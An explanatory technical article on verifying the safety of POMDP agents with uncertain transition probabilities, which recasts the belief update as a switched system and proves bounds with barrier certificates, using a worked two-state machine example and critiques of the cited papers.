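# Robust decision making under partial observability as safety verification of an uncertain hybrid system

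## What problem does the agent face, and why are guarantees hard to get?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent's actions have random outcomes, and its sensors give only noisy information about the resulting state. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trace the model to work by Åström in 1965 and list robot navigation, collision avoidance, medical treatment planning and dialogue systems among its uses.

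The standard model assumes that the agent knows every probability exactly, but engineers seldom know them that well. A sensor may be less accurate than its data sheet states, or a part may break and change how the whole system responds. In *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018) asked how to guarantee safe behaviour when the agent knows the probabilities only within bounds. They treated the agent's changing estimate of the state as the state of a switched system (a system with several update rules, one of which is active at each step). They then used a tool from control theory called a barrier certificate, a function that proves the estimate never enters a forbidden region. The researchers presented the work as a contribution to robust decision-making and safe exploration, two problems they took from the AI safety literature,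 and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

### The model and the machine

The fully visible case is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set Q of states, a distribution over starting states, a finite set A of actions and a transition function T, where T(q, a, q′) is the probability that action a in state q leads to state q′. Earlier states and actions don't affect that probability. The agent always knows its current state, so its policy, which is its rule for picking actions, can list an action for each state.

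In a POMDP, the agent receives sensor observations instead of knowing the current state. The model adds a finite set Z of observations and an observation function O, where O(q′, a, z) is the probability of observing z after action a has led to state q′.

The running example is a small machine that is either working or faulty. The agent can "drive" it or "reset" it. Under "drive", a working machine fails with probability θ, which lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, and a faulty one stays faulty with probability 0.2, so most faults clear by themselves. Under "reset", a working machine fails with probability at most 0.02, and a faulty one stays faulty with probability 0.05. The agent never sees the machine's state. After each action it hears an alarm or silence, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.6 if the machine is now faulty and 0.2 if it is working.

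An agent that reacts only to its latest observation performs badly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building. If the robot goes only by what it currently sees, it must take the same action in every corridor that looks the same. It needs memory, which it can store compactly as a belief, the probability of each state given the actions taken and observations received so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once it is computed correctly, more detail about the past would add no information about the current state. A policy for a POMDP can therefore map beliefs to actions.

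With n states, a belief is a list of n non-negative numbers that add up to one. For the machine, the probability x of a fault is enough to specify the belief, and it starts at 0.05. An example of a policy is "drive while x is below 0.1, otherwise reset."

### How an observation changes the belief

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z. It can work out its new belief in two steps.

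First it predicts. Before the observation comes in, the probability of being in q′ is the sum over all the ways of getting there:

p(q′) = Σ_q T(q, a, q′) · b(q)

Then it corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule. The probability of q′ given z is the probability of z given q′, times the predicted probability of q′, divided by the overall probability of z:

b′(q′) = O(q′, a, z) · p(q′) / Σ_q O(q, a, z) · p(q)

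The denominator is the same for every q′ and makes the new belief sum to one. Dividing by it also makes the new belief a nonlinear function of the old one.

Suppose the machine has θ = 0.05 and the agent drives once from x = 0.05. The machine can be faulty afterwards because it was working and failed, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, or because it was faulty and stayed so, with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The predicted fault probability is therefore 0.0575. The probability of a fault together with an alarm is 0.6 × 0.0575 = 0.0345, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.2 × 0.9425 = 0.1885. If the alarm sounds, the new belief is 0.0345 / (0.0345 + 0.1885), or about 0.155. The alarm about triples the agent's estimate, but a fault remains unlikely because the machine was much more likely to be working before the alarm sounded. If the machine had stayed silent, x would have dropped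 to about 0.030.

An agent can also learn a lot about where it is from what it fails to observe. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A robot starts with equal belief in the three plain squares and moves east, with a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. If it does not see the goal, its beliefs in the first, second and fourth squares become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.736, although it has never seen anything that distinguishes that square from the other plain ones.

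### Probabilities known only within bounds

In an uncertain POMDP, which recent work mostly calls a robust POMDP, some of the transition or observation probabilities are known only to lie in given sets. Ahmadi and colleagues require each uncertain transition probability T(q, a, q′) to lie in its own interval [l, u]. They treat uncertain observation probabilities the same way, but develop the theory only for uncertain transitions. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) makes the same restriction and argues that it loses no generality.

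Picking one value from each interval gives an ordinary POMDP, called an instantiation of the uncertain POMDP. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) calls a probability nominal if the two ends of its interval coincide, and requires a robust policy to meet its specification in every instantiation. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) requires each transition to exist either in all instantiations or in none, so an interval cannot run from zero to a positive number. The 2018 definition allows such intervals, and the machine has one, since the chance of a new failure under "reset" may be anything from 0 to 0.02.

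The intervals create a difficulty for the agent, which needs a specific value of θ to update its belief. The single set of probabilities it assumes for this purpose is its nominal model. An agent that assumes θ = 0.02 predicts a fault probability of 0.029 after one drive and raises it to 0.082 after the alarm. With θ = 0.05, the same drive and alarm gave 0.155.

### The two requirements

The first requirement in the 2018 paper is safety. The user specifies a set of unsafe states, a future time t* and a limit λ, and asks whether g(b(q)) ≤ λ holds at time t* for every unsafe state q. In the simplest case, g returns the belief unchanged, so the condition limits the probability that the agent assigns to each unsafe state. The beliefs that violate the condition form the unsafe belief set.

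Let "faulty" be the machine's unsafe state and let λ be 0.1. The requirement at t* = 1 is then x ≤ 0.1. After a drive followed by an alarm, it holds if θ = 0.02 but fails if θ = 0.05. Because θ is unknown, a robust guarantee must cover the worse case.

When there are several unsafe states, the agent's total belief that it is in danger can exceed a limit applied to each state separately. For example, two unsafe states with belief 0.08 each both pass a limit of 0.1, but the total is 0.16. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that assumes known probabilities, instead bounds the sum of the beliefs over all unsafe states. It also adds a version of this bound that must hold at every time, not only at one.

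The second requirement, called optimality, is that the sum of r(b, a) from time 0 to t* stays at or below a limit γ. Here r(b, a) is the average of a function R(q, a) over the belief, Σ_q b(q) · R(q, a). The paper calls R a reward, but a guarantee that the total stays low makes more sense if R is a cost, such as fuel or lost time. If each step with a faulty machine costs 10 units, the expected cost is 0.5 at x = 0.05 and about 1.55 at x = 0.155, for a total of about 2.05 over the two steps. The name "optimality" is also too strong, because a policy can meet the limit when another may well have a lower total cost.

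The paper's introduction describes the problem as providing a policy that is both safe and optimal. The two formal problems are narrower, since both require checking whether a bound holds.

### How hard is it?

Ahmadi and colleagues motivate their indirect method by how hard POMDPs are to solve. They say that checking either requirement directly is PSPACE-hard and that computing policies over the whole belief space is undecidable. Both claims have a basis in the literature, but they apply to different planning horizons.

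Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that, over a fixed, finite number of steps, an agent that sees the state can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time, but the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class. Under partial observability, the agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, however much it computes beforehand. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) restates the hardness result in terms of a question very close to safety, namely whether some policy avoids every penalized combination of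 state and action with certainty, over a number of steps no larger than the number of states.

In the machine example, the work comes from the number of possible histories. Two actions and two observations give four continuations at every step, so there are about a million different histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty.

The 1987 result is about finding a good policy, which is a different problem from the 2018 safety check over all possible actions. If the probabilities are known and t* is not enormous, any failure of the bound has a short proof, because anyone can run a single list of actions and observations through the update and check that the belief exceeds λ. The PSPACE result therefore does not carry over directly. But a safety guarantee requires showing that none of the trillion lists breaks the bound, and there is no obvious short proof of that.

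Without a limit on the number of steps, some questions become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every input. The best-known case, reviewed by Fijalkow and colleagues, is computing the highest probability with which any policy can reach a set of target states. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can even approximate this probability for all POMDPs. No algorithm can reliably tell a POMDP in which it exceeds 2/3 from one in which it is below 1/3.

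Safety is somewhat easier to analyze. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying out of the bad states forever, to any precision and in every POMDP. But Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, found that for robust POMDPs whose probabilities may change at every step, it is undecidable whether the agent can keep the probability of permanent safety at or above a given threshold. An algorithm may keep improving its approximation without ever determining which side of the threshold the true value lies on. The question is decidable if the user requires safety with probability 1, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

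With known probabilities and one starting belief, the check at a single time is decidable, because there are only finitely many histories of a given length and a program can try them all, though slowly. The 2019 follow-up overstates the difficulty by describing even this check as undecidable.

### Upper bound or lower bound?

In practice people solve POMDPs approximately, often with point-based methods. These methods pick a finite sample of beliefs, compute a good plan for each, and estimate the value of any other belief as the best value any of these plans achieves from it. Ahmadi and colleagues object that, for a given POMDP, one cannot tell whether the computed probability of meeting the requirement is an upper or a lower bound on the true one. A safety case could not rely on a computed 0.99 probability of staying safe, because the true probability might be lower.

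The objection is too strong as a general statement. The basic point-based method takes the best of a few plans, which cannot be better than the best of all plans, so it gives a lower bound on the optimal value. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses the technique for this reason. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, describe heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a point-based method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value and narrows the gap between them. They first published it in 2004, in a paper that Ahmadi and colleagues cite as the source of their Mars rover example.

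The objection has more force for safety, because HSVI's guarantees rely on discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives after n steps by the nth power of a factor below one. The probability of reaching a state should not be discounted. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, showed that discounting makes the method's upper bound on this probability wrong. With a factor of 0.95, an event that is certain to happen after 20 steps counts for only about 0.36. If the event is a crash, discounting understates the risk. Setting the factor to one does not fix the method, because its search can then loop through the same beliefs forever. Ho and colleagues built a variant with correct upper and lower bounds and proved that the lower bound converges to the true value under certain conditions.

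The 2019 follow-up adds a better argument about coverage. The known error bound for point-based value iteration requires samples that lie close together across the whole reachable set, meaning all the beliefs that can arise from the starting one, and nobody knows that set in advance. Interval probabilities add another difficulty, because HSVI and the variant by Ho and colleagues both compute their bounds for a single, fully specified POMDP. To apply either method to the machine, a user would first have to choose a value of θ, and bounds computed for θ = 0.02 give no assurance if the machine's true θ is 0.05.

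## How does the agent's changing belief become a hybrid system?

Ahmadi and colleagues avoid choosing a value of θ by studying how the belief changes instead of searching for a good plan. The belief update takes one belief and returns the next, so it is a dynamical system of the kind control engineers analyze.

### Hybrid and switched systems

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how the state changes over time. In a hybrid system, one part of the state varies continuously, another takes one of a few discrete values, and each influences the other. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give the example of an air-conditioned room. The temperature varies continuously, following the laws of heat flow, while the air conditioner is either on or off.

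A switched system has a simpler discrete part. The system consists of a finite list of update rules, called modes, and a switching signal that determines which mode is active. Lin and Antsaklis use "hybrid" and "switched" interchangeably, but Hespanha's review of Daniel Liberzon's book *Switching Systems and Control* reserves "switched" for models with simple discrete dynamics. The discrete part is simplest when the analyst ignores the logic behind the switching and allows every sequence of modes.

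Time in a hybrid system can run in steps. For example, the room's temperature might move a tenth of the way towards 30 °C each minute with the air conditioner off, and a tenth of the way towards 15 °C with it on. From 24 °C, the next value is 24.6 °C in the off mode and 23.1 °C in the on mode. "Continuous" describes the values the temperature can take, not the passage of time. A POMDP agent's belief also changes in steps.

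Switching between modes can produce behavior that no single mode has. Lin and Antsaklis point out that a system may diverge even though each of its modes would converge on its own. Similarly, checking each action in a plan separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. A robot in front of a locked door that opens onto a staircase can safely push the door all day, or turn the key all day, but if it turns the key and then pushes, it falls.

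### The translation, item by item

| Uncertain POMDP | Switched system | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief b | Continuous state | Fault probability x |
| Action a | Mode | "Drive" or "reset" |
| Observation z | Outside input | Alarm or silence |
| Unknown probabilities θ | Uncertain parameters | Chances of a new failure |
| Safety requirement | Unsafe set of beliefs | All x above 0.1 |

With these substitutions, the belief update becomes

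b_t = f_a(b_{t−1}, θ, z_t)

Each action has its own function f_a. The observation is an outside input that the agent does not choose, like a gust of wind hitting an aircraft. The machine's real condition, working or faulty, does not appear in the equation.

The symbol θ now stands for the list of all uncertain probabilities. Since each has its own interval, the set of all combinations, Θ, is a box. The definition by Ahmadi and colleagues omits the condition that the probabilities of leaving a state must add up to one. If an action can lead to three states, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the box includes combinations that add up to 0.6 or 1.5. A safety proof for the whole box still covers every valid model, but the attempt to find one may fail because of a combination that could never occur.

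For the machine, the unsafe set is the part of the line from 0 to 1 above 0.1. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and a limit on the probability of one state cuts off a corner.

The function f_a is the two-step update from the previous section written as a single formula. Its entry for state q′ is

O(q′, a, z) · Σ_q T(q, a, q′) · b(q) / Σ_s O(s, a, z) · Σ_q T(q, a, s) · b(q)

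where s runs over all states. For fixed probabilities, the numerator multiplies each entry of the old belief by a constant and adds the results, so it is linear in the belief. The denominator is the sum of all such numerators and is linear too. Their ratio is not, and this is why results for linear switched systems, which make up most of Lin and Antsaklis's chapter, do not apply directly.

Control engineers already use a belief update of this general kind. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise, in the 2020 journal version of their follow-up. The filter represents the belief as an estimated mean and a covariance matrix, and updates both with each new measurement. The same translation also works outside robotics. In *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* (2018), the modes are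 the examples a teacher can show a learner, and the state is a belief over hypotheses.

### The machine as a system in one dimension

The machine has two unknown probabilities. Let θ again be the chance that a working machine fails under "drive", and let φ be the same chance under "reset". The predicted fault probability p is then

- θ + (0.2 − θ)x after "drive"
- φ + (0.05 − φ)x after "reset"

An alarm changes p to 3p / (1 + 2p), and silence changes it to p / (2 − p). Substituting the highest values, θ = 0.05 and φ = 0.02, gives four rules:

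| Action and observation | Next value of x | Where x settles if the pair repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Drive, alarm | (0.15 + 0.45x) / (1.1 + 0.3x) | 0.210 |
| Drive, silence | (0.05 + 0.15x) / (1.95 − 0.15x) | 0.028 |
| Reset, alarm | (0.06 + 0.09x) / (1.04 + 0.06x) | 0.063 |
| Reset, silence | (0.02 + 0.03x) / (1.98 − 0.03x) | 0.010 |

If an agent starts with a belief of 0.05, always drives and always hears an alarm, its belief rises to 0.155, 0.192, 0.204 and then 0.208. The rise levels off where the belief x equals its own next value, which gives 0.3x² + 0.65x − 0.15 = 0. The only positive solution is about 0.210.

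The belief approaches this value from any starting point. The slope of the function is 0.45 / (1.1 + 0.3x)², which is positive and never exceeds 0.372 for x between 0 and 1. Each further alarm therefore reduces the belief's distance from this value to at most 37.2% of what it was. Even if the agent begins certain of a fault, its belief drops to 0.43 after one drive and one alarm.

Even endless alarms do not convince the agent that the machine is faulty, because four in five faults clear during the next drive. At x = 0.210, the prediction step lowers the fault probability to 0.082, and the alarm raises it back to 0.210.

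This run is also the worst case. The predicted fault probability is higher after driving than after resetting, an alarm raises the belief more than silence does, and a higher θ or starting belief can only raise the result. Therefore, no run that starts at 0.05 can take x above 0.210.

Even at the lower failure rate of θ = 0.02, unbroken alarms take x above the limit of 0.1 on the third step. The value of x is 0.082 after one step, 0.098 after two and 0.105 after three, and it eventually rises to 0.111.

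### With and without a given policy

If no policy has been chosen, Ahmadi and colleagues analyze the system under arbitrary switching, where any mode may be active at any step. A result proved this way holds for every policy, including those that do not use the belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) defines a POMDP policy as a function from the full history of actions and observations to the next action, and there are infinitely many such functions. However much of the history a policy uses, and even if it is randomized, it must pick one of the listed actions at each step, so every run it produces is also a run of the arbitrarily switched system.

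The drawback is that the requirement must also hold under poor policies. Lin and Antsaklis note that always choosing the same mode is a valid switching sequence, so one bad mode breaks the guarantee. With θ = 0.05, a drive followed by an alarm gives a belief of at least 0.136, even if the agent was certain beforehand that the machine worked. The limit of 0.1 therefore fails under arbitrary switching. A limit of 0.25 holds, so an engineer who accepts it can choose the policy for performance alone.

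When the agent follows a policy, its belief determines the active mode, which is called state-dependent switching. The policy "drive while x is below 0.1, otherwise reset" divides the line of beliefs into two regions, with the drive rules active in the lower region and the reset rules in the upper. With an alarm at every step and the highest failure rates, x now goes from 0.05 to 0.155, then to 0.070, 0.162 and 0.071, and keeps alternating between about 0.071 and 0.162.

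The policy drives only when the belief x is below 0.1, and a drive followed by an alarm then cannot take x above 0.173. So a limit of 0.2 holds under this policy, although it fails at the third alarm under arbitrary switching. This assumes that the policy uses the belief computed with the true probabilities. An agent that uses a nominal model may compute a value below 0.1 and drive when the correct value is higher.

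Real policies can divide the belief space into many more regions than there are actions. The number depends on how the policy was computed, as Ahmadi and colleagues note in their 2019 follow-up. Value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the last step, represents the value of each plan as a linear function of the belief, stored as an α-vector. The policy takes the action associated with the α-vector that gives the highest value at the current belief.

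*Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* describes how the number of these vectors grows. If one step has N vectors, the step before it requires computing A·N^O vectors, where A is the number of actions and O is the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, a single starting vector leads to 2 vectors, then 8, 128 and 32,768, although many of them may be redundant.

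Fixed regions alone don't describe every policy. The course notes *Switched systems* distinguish state-dependent switching from time-driven switching, where the active mode is a function of time. The best policy for a fixed number of steps often switches based on both state and time, because an agent may take a risk on the last step that it would avoid on the first. A policy may also keep a small memory, for example to reset after every third drive. This memory adds a discrete part to the state, which makes the result a hybrid system in the fuller sense.

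Ahmadi and colleagues remark that with a fixed policy and finitely many states, the reachable states can be found by solving a system of linear equations. This works for policies with finite memory, since the machine and the memory together have finitely many configurations. A policy that reads the exact belief can encounter infinitely many beliefs, so the switched system is still useful when the policy is known.

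### A cost limit as a moving boundary

The second requirement limits the total expected cost from time 0 to t*. This total depends on the whole run, while an unsafe set contains individual beliefs, so Ahmadi and colleagues divide the limit γ into a budget γ(t) for each step, with budgets that add up to at most γ. A belief is then unsafe at time t if its expected cost exceeds γ(t). A run that stays within every budget also stays within the total limit.

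For the machine, a faulty step costs 10 units, so the expected cost of a step is 10x. Suppose the total expected cost over times 0 and 1 may be at most 2.5. Splitting this total into budgets of 0.7 and 1.8 limits x to 0.07 at time 0 and 0.18 at time 1. Both limits hold, since x starts at 0.05 and cannot exceed 0.155 after one step. An equal split fails because it allows only 1.25 at time 1, when the expected cost can reach 1.55, even though the worst-case total of about 2.05 is within the overall limit.

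For some systems, no split of the total budget into a budget for each step works. Suppose one possible run has a cost of 2 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another has a cost of 0 and then 2. Neither run's total exceeds 2, but the budget would have to be 2 at each step, which adds up to 4. This does not happen with the machine, because the run of unbroken alarms has the highest cost at every step.

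The boundary may also depend on the action. If resetting costs an extra unit, the same belief can be within the budget for "drive" but over it for "reset". Under arbitrary switching, a belief must therefore count as unsafe if any available action would exceed the budget.

Proving the cost limit requires showing that the belief stays out of the unsafe set at every time up to t*. The 2018 corollary reuses a condition from the safety theorem that applies only at t*, so the corollary's conclusion follows only if the condition is extended to the earlier times.

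### What the translation keeps and what it drops

The switched system tracks the belief exactly, because f_a is Bayes' rule and the state can be any belief. The belief can also replace the history without loss. Fijalkow and colleagues state that, after any possible history of actions and observations, the process continues exactly as if it had started from the current belief, with the agent following the rest of its strategy.

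The formula does not define a next belief when an observation is impossible after a given belief and action, because the denominator is then zero. This can happen in the two-state example in the 2019 follow-up, where one action leaves the state unchanged, the other swaps the two states, and each observation corresponds to one state. If observations are perfectly reliable and an agent certain of the first state chooses to stay, it cannot observe the second, and the formula gives 0/0 for that observation. The safety theorem requires a condition to hold for every belief and every observation, so a user must exclude such cases. They do not arise in the machine example, where each observation always has probability at least 0.2.

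The translation drops the probability of each observation. For "drive", an alarm and θ = 0.05, the original denominator was 0.22 + 0.06x, which is the probability of hearing an alarm. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by five gives the simpler formula in the table. The next belief is the same, but the denominator is no longer a probability. The switched system uses only the ratio, so it behaves the same whether an alarm is common or rare.

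If the agent drives five times from x = 0.05 with θ = 0.05, the probability of five silences is about 0.29, while the probability of five alarms is about 0.0006, or roughly one in 1,600. The switched system includes both runs without their probabilities. It can therefore be used to show that a belief is unreachable, but not how often a reachable belief will occur.

The belief MDP retains the probabilities. It is the standard fully observable model in which each belief is a state and each observation leads to a next belief. Dynamic programming then weights the value of each possible next belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it.

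### Systems that are hybrid to begin with

The field of partially observable stochastic hybrid systems has a similar name, but there the physical system itself is hybrid. If the air-conditioned room has a noisy thermometer, its hidden state consists of an exact temperature and a mode. A belief must then assign probability to a continuum of temperatures in each mode, so it is a function rather than a finite list of numbers. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* studies problems of this kind and uses temperature regulation as its example.

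The 2014 method must therefore approximate the belief, either by dividing the continuous states into finitely many cells or by representing the belief as a mixture of Gaussians. Its belief also has to include whether the hidden state has already left the safe region, because the method calculates the probability that the system has been safe throughout. The belief in the 2018 paper describes only the present state.

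A belief over a continuous state can also be hybrid because it changes both smoothly and in jumps. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, study robots that move continuously but receive measurements only at separate moments. Between measurements, the belief spreads and drifts according to a differential equation, and at each measurement it jumps. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) describes the same alternation for a belief made up of sample points, which represent the possible positions of objects around a robot. Both works use "hybrid" in this sense. The belief in the 2018 paper changes only in jumps from one step to the next.

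The unknown parameter has a different role in *Belief-Informed Hybrid Control with Almost-Sure Target-Set Convergence* (Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues, 2026), where the controller sees the state of a hybrid physical system but does not know a fixed parameter θ. The belief is a probability distribution over θ, which the controller can learn by acting. In one simulation, the controller must bring a point to a target without knowing whether its commands push inwards or outwards, and it starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. A small test push raises the expected squared distance by about 0.5% but reveals the direction, and the controller then brings the point within 0.01 of the target in at most 11 decisions. The switched system of Ahmadi and colleagues assigns no probabilities to θ, so the whole interval stays in the analysis even if a long run of observations makes a value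 near 0.02 far more plausible than 0.05.

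## How can a barrier certificate prove that no run is unsafe?

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each belief at each time. B is negative at the start and positive at every unsafe belief, and no step can increase it. B therefore stays negative throughout a run, so the run cannot reach an unsafe belief. Proving safety this way requires checking a few inequalities about a single step instead of enumerating all possible histories.

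### From stability to safety

The reasoning comes from a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the 1890s to prove that a system is stable. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so we can tell without calculating its path that it must come to rest at the bottom. Lyapunov's method replaces energy with any function that is lowest at the resting point and falls along every path.

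*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) applied the same kind of argument to safety. It took barrier certificates from earlier work on model validation, which tests whether a model could have produced measured data. Nearly all methods for verifying hybrid systems at the time computed the reachable set, exactly or approximately, which is difficult when the system is nonlinear or uncertain. A certificate makes that computation unnecessary. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presented both the worst-case method and a version for random systems that bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

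The 2004 theorem for a continuously changing system requires B to be positive on the unsafe set and at most zero on the starting set. B must also not increase at any state where it equals zero. These conditions are enough because B would have to rise above zero for a run to become unsafe.

The last requirement makes certificates hard to search for, because the states where B equals zero depend on B itself. The average of two valid certificates may be invalid, so the set of certificates is not convex and standard convex optimization does not apply. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter condition, which requires that B not increase anywhere. The average of two certificates that meet this condition is always a certificate, but the condition rules out some functions that prove safety under the first one.

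### The 2018 theorem

Ahmadi and colleagues adapt the stricter condition to beliefs, which change in steps, and let B depend on time. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. B(t*, b) > 0 for every belief b in the unsafe set.
2. B(0, b) < 0 for every possible starting belief b.
3. B(t, f_a(b, θ, z)) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every step t from 1 to t*, every action a, every θ in Θ, every observation z and every belief b.

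If such a function exists, no run from an allowed starting belief is in the unsafe set at time t*.

To prove this, suppose that some run does end in the unsafe set. Applying the third condition to each of its steps gives

B(t*, b_t*) ≤ B(t* − 1, b_{t*−1}) ≤ … ≤ B(0, b_0) < 0

where the last inequality is the second condition. But the first condition says that B(t*, b_t*) is positive, which is a contradiction.

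The proof does not use Bayes' rule, so it works for any switched system. Because the third condition covers every action at every step, the result holds under arbitrary switching.

The certificate proves safety only at time t*. A certificate for t* = 10 would not rule out a belief that enters the unsafe set at step 3 and leaves it by step 10. To cover earlier times as well, B must be positive on the unsafe set at each of them.

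The third condition applies to every belief, including those that no run visits. The user therefore doesn't need to know the reachable set, but a function can fail the condition solely because of a belief that never occurs.

### A certificate for the machine

For the machine, the following function proves that the fault probability x never exceeds 0.22, whatever the agent does:

B(t, x) = 3^t (x − 0.22)

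At the start, x = 0.05 and B = −0.17, so the second condition holds. At every time, B is positive whenever x is above 0.22, so the first condition holds for any choice of t*.

Let x′ be the belief after one step from x. The third condition says that 3^t (x′ − 0.22) ≤ 3^{t−1} (x − 0.22). Dividing both sides by 3^{t−1} and rearranging gives

x′ ≤ (x + 0.44) / 3

It is enough to check this for the combination that produces the highest x′, which is "drive" followed by an alarm with θ = 0.05. In that case x′ = (0.15 + 0.45x) / (1.1 + 0.3x). Multiplying both sides by the positive quantity 3(1.1 + 0.3x) and collecting terms leaves

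0.3x² − 0.118x + 0.034 ≥ 0

The discriminant of this quadratic is 0.118² − 4 × 0.3 × 0.034, or about −0.027. Since it is negative and the coefficient of x² is positive, the quadratic is positive for every x.

The certificate also bounds x at each step. B starts at −0.17 and cannot increase, so 3^t (x − 0.22) ≤ −0.17 at time t, and therefore x ≤ 0.22 − 0.17 / 3^t.

| Time | Bound on x from the certificate | Highest x that can occur |
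|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.218 | 0.208 |
| All times | 0.220 | 0.210 |

The gap of about 0.01 in the last row comes from choosing 0.22 to keep the arithmetic simple. The function 3^t (x − 0.2104) passes the same three checks, and under unbroken alarms the belief approaches 0.21035, to five decimal places. The method can therefore prove an almost exact limit for this machine.

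### What the time factor does

Without the factor 3^t, the function is x − 0.22, and the third condition requires that the belief x never rises. This fails at the first step, when a drive and an alarm raise x from 0.05 to 0.155 and the function from −0.17 to −0.065, even though the function is still negative and the agent is still safe. The factor triples the value at time 1 to about −0.196, which is lower than −0.17.

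The factor of 3 allows the belief to approach 0.22 from below, as long as each step leaves at least a third of the remaining distance. A factor of 2 would require each step to leave at least half. It fails because a drive and an alarm take the belief from x = 0 to 0.136, which leaves 0.084 of the original 0.22, less than half.

A factor of 5 fails for a different reason. Above 0.22, the factor limits how much of the excess may remain after a step. When the agent is certain of a fault (x = 1), the excess is 0.78, and a factor of 5 would require it to fall to 0.156 or less. After a drive and an alarm, it is still 0.209. The factor therefore fails the theorem's condition at x = 1, even though no run from 0.05 reaches that belief and the factor would pass at every belief up to 0.22.

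Prajna and Jadbabaie allow the same adjustment when a hybrid system jumps. They require B after the jump to be at most σ times B before it, for a fixed σ ≥ 0. The machine's certificate corresponds to σ = 1/3. They also give a weaker condition, which requires only that B stays at or below zero if it was there before the jump. The plain function x − 0.22 satisfies the weaker condition, because any x up to 0.22 leads to an x′ of at most 0.214. So x − 0.22 proves safety even though it does not meet the conditions of the 2018 theorem.

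The 2018 theorem does accept some functions without a time factor. One is max(x, 0.215) − 0.22, which equals −0.005 for all beliefs up to 0.215 and rises after that. Any belief in the flat part leads to another belief in the flat part, and any belief above it decreases.

But no polynomial in x alone can work. For a given θ, repeated drives with alarms take any belief towards a settling value, which is 0.111 for θ = 0.02 and 0.210 for θ = 0.05. B cannot increase on the way, so it is no higher at the settling value than at any other belief. As θ varies from 0.02 to 0.05, the settling values fill the interval from 0.111 to 0.210, so B must be at its minimum throughout that interval. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot be negative at 0.05 and positive above 0.22. The computer search that Ahmadi and colleagues use looks only for polynomials, so any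 certificate it finds for the machine must involve time.

### Enclosing the reachable beliefs

In their 2019 follow-up, Ahmadi and colleagues add a method for estimating the reachable belief set of a POMDP with known probabilities. The estimate would also be useful for choosing samples in point-based planning.

The method looks for a function V of the belief. Its sublevel set consists of all beliefs with V(b) ≤ 1. The theorem requires the starting belief to lie in this set, and it requires

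V(f_a(b, z)) < V(b)

for every action, every observation and every belief b in the set. It concludes that no run leaves the set, so all reachable beliefs are inside. The set may also contain unreachable beliefs, which makes it an over-approximation.

The conclusion follows from the conditions, but no continuous function V can satisfy them. The set of all beliefs is closed and bounded, so a continuous V reaches its minimum at some belief. That belief is in the sublevel set, since V is no higher there than at the starting belief. The conditions then require V at the next belief to be below this minimum, which is impossible.

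In the machine example, when x = 0.210 and θ = 0.05, a drive and an alarm leave the belief unchanged, so V cannot decrease. Lyapunov's method avoids this problem by requiring a strict decrease everywhere except at the resting point.

The 2020 journal version of the follow-up keeps the strict inequality. Ahmadi and colleagues add that V is only "Lyapunov-like", since they don't require it to be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but this does not affect the problem.

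Requiring V(f_a(b, z)) ≤ V(b) fixes the problem, because a run that starts with V at most 1 then keeps it there, as the conclusion needs. It is also enough to require the weaker condition that V(f_a(b, z)) ≤ 1 whenever V(b) ≤ 1. The function V(x) = x / 0.22 meets this weaker condition for the machine, even though V rises when x goes from 0.05 to 0.155. It therefore shows that all reachable beliefs lie between 0 and 0.22.

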